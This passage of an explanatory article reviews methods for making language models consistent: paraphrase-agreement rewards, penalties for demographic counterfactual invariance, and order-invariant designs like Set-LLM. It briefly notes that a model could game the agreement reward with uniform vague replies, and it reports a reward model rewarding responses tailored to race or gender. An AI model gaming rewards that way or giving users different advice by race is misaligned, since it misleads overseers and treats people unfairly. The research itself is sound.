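2. Each answer earns a reward for the words it shares with answers to the other paraphrases. Comparing all 24 answers in this way would take 480 comparisons, so the program compares each with only three others, which takes 72.
3. If a reference answer is available, each answer also earns a reward for matching it.
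4. The program adjusts the model to make the answers with higher rewards more likely.

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, on trivia questions. A language model judged whether the answers to different paraphrases conveyed the same information.

| Reward used in training | Exactly right | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
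| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding only agreement between answers improved accuracy by 9.5 points, although the model got no feedback on whether its answers were right. This is probably because invented answers vary more than correct ones when the wording and the documents change. The training used eight data-centre GPUs, but the finished model needs only one run per question, whereas voting needs several.

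Agreement on wrong answers remained common. On MuSiQue, a collection of questions that require several facts, training with both rewards raised agreement for Llama 3.1 8B from 48.2% to 72.3%, but the share of answers containing the correct one rose only from 12% to 25%. At most about a quarter of the pairs can have agreed on a right answer, so in nearly half of all pairs both answers were wrong in the same way. The study argues that consistent errors are still better than unpredictable ones. That is debatable, because a user who rephrases a question to check an answer, or a program that measures semantic entropy, relies on varying answers as a warning.

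Without reference answers, a model could earn the full reward by giving the same vague reply to everything. The researchers therefore added a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. On requests for simple explanations, agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and judged accuracy from 74% to 78%. On another collection, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. These results are evidence that the model did not collapse into vague replies, but they do not directly show whether it still changes its answer when a small change to the question alters the right answer.

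### Training on prompts that differ in one detail

Demographic details are a harder test because they matter to some requests and not to others. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. For example, both people in a pair might ask how to reach a long-term savings goal.

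The two prompts differ in meaning, so whether they should get the same advice is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the pairs using a policy written with domain experts. It labelled 1,737 pairs as needing the same response and 379 as needing different ones, such as a request for notable female film-makers paired with one for notable male film-makers. For the other 466, the responses could be the same or different. Demir and colleagues accept that these labels involve contestable value judgements.

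Ordinary training does not enforce invariance even on the first group. It uses a reward model, a program that scores responses and has learned from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the reward model's own training depends only on

r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response).

Adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores, so scores for different prompts have no common scale. The language model then learns by GRPO, which compares each response only with others to the same prompt. Neither stage compares the responses given to the two people.

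The reward model can also encourage different treatment. Demir and colleagues had a widely used reward model score identical responses under paired prompts that differed in the person's race or gender. Scores were about 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. This constant preference cancels out in GRPO. But responses also scored an extra 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender under the prompt they were written for, which rewards the language model for tailoring its responses to race or gender.

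The most successful of their four remedies compares both sets of responses under a single prompt. Let x and x′ be the paired prompts, y and y′ the responses to them, and τ a program that swaps words such as "she" and "he". The training adds the penalty

½(average r(x, y) − average r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½(average r(x′, y′) − average r(x′, τ(y)))².

Suppose that, under a woman's prompt, scores average 7 for the responses written for her and 5 for those written for a man, after the swap. The first half of the penalty is then ½ × 2² = 2. Any constant that the reward model adds for that prompt cancels out. The penalty is zero when the averages match, which can happen even when the advice differs.

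The experiments started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first been trained on conversations that don't mention people. Each training run took about 30 hours on three GPUs. Ordinary training made the model more helpful but less invariant. The gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions widened, and judges gave lower ratings for equal substance, tone and assumed ability. Training with the new penalty made the model about as helpful as ordinary training did, and the resulting model received the highest ratings for invariance, but the gap was still wider than in the starting model. The judges were language models, and their agreement was only fair after correcting for chance, so small differences in the ratings mean little.

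A simpler remedy penalised the model for giving each next word different probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but poorly on longer replies, where small differences at each word could add up to different advice, as they did in the savings example. The white person got a reply that race had no bearing on the goal, while the black person got suggestions to turn to black-led institutions and churches.

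Demir and colleagues also checked whether the model still adapted its responses when it should. They trained it on a mixture of prompts and applied the penalty only to pairs that needed the same response. The judges' ratings on the other pairs stayed close to those of the starting model, whereas ordinary training lowered them. But on multiple-choice questions that required treating the groups differently, the model got fewer right with the penalty than without it. The gap in yes-or-no decisions also ended up just as large. Some of the gain in invariance therefore came with a loss of useful sensitivity.

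### Building in invariance to order

Training makes matching answers more likely, while changing the model's structure can guarantee them for certain reformulations. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that average performance stay roughly the same when someone reorders the options or documents in a prompt. A model can meet that standard even if many of its individual answers change. Egressy and Stühmer prove that their design gives exactly the same output for every order.

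Language models get information about order from two places. Each word, or part of a word, has a position number, and it can usually draw only on the words before it. Set-LLM changes both:

1. It numbers the words of every option from the same starting point, so moving an option does not change its numbers.
2. It lets the words of the prompt draw on later words as well as earlier ones, except that the words of one option cannot draw on those of another.

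The model can still compare the options when it writes its answer, because the answer draws on all of them. The block in step 2 keeps the contents of each option together. Without it, "Paris is great" and "London is awful" would look the same as "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because nothing would tie each adjective to its city.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so Egressy and Stühmer had to run the model at higher precision to keep rounding errors from affecting the answer. They also had to retrain existing models to work with the new design. After retraining, Gemma 2B answered 65.0% of the science questions correctly in every order and the other 35% incorrectly in every order. It needed one run per question instead of the 24 needed for a vote. Across five models and four tests, Set-LLM was more accurate than the ordinary model's average over orders in 18 of 20 cases, and more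 accurate than voting in 16.

*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also gives the options shared positions and stops them from drawing on one another, in models that process images as well as text. Unlike Set-LLM, it still lets each word in an option draw only on that option's earlier words. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) lets documents draw on one another, so the model can connect facts from different documents before it starts to answer. It assigns the documents' positions by the importance the model calculates for each, instead of by their original order.

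These guarantees cover only reorderings of items that the system has marked as an unordered list. They don't apply if someone rewords the question, replaces an option with a synonym or rewrites "√x ≥ 0" as "0 ≤ √x". Even the labels A, B and C can reintroduce an order, so Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from one of their tests.

Sometimes the order is part of the question. If one undated message puts a meeting on Monday and a later one moves it to Tuesday, a model that ignores their order cannot tell which day is right. The meaning of "None of the above" also depends on its position in the list. Someone therefore has to decide in advance when order matters. Wrongly treating it as irrelevant guarantees that the model will give the same answer to questions that should have different ones.
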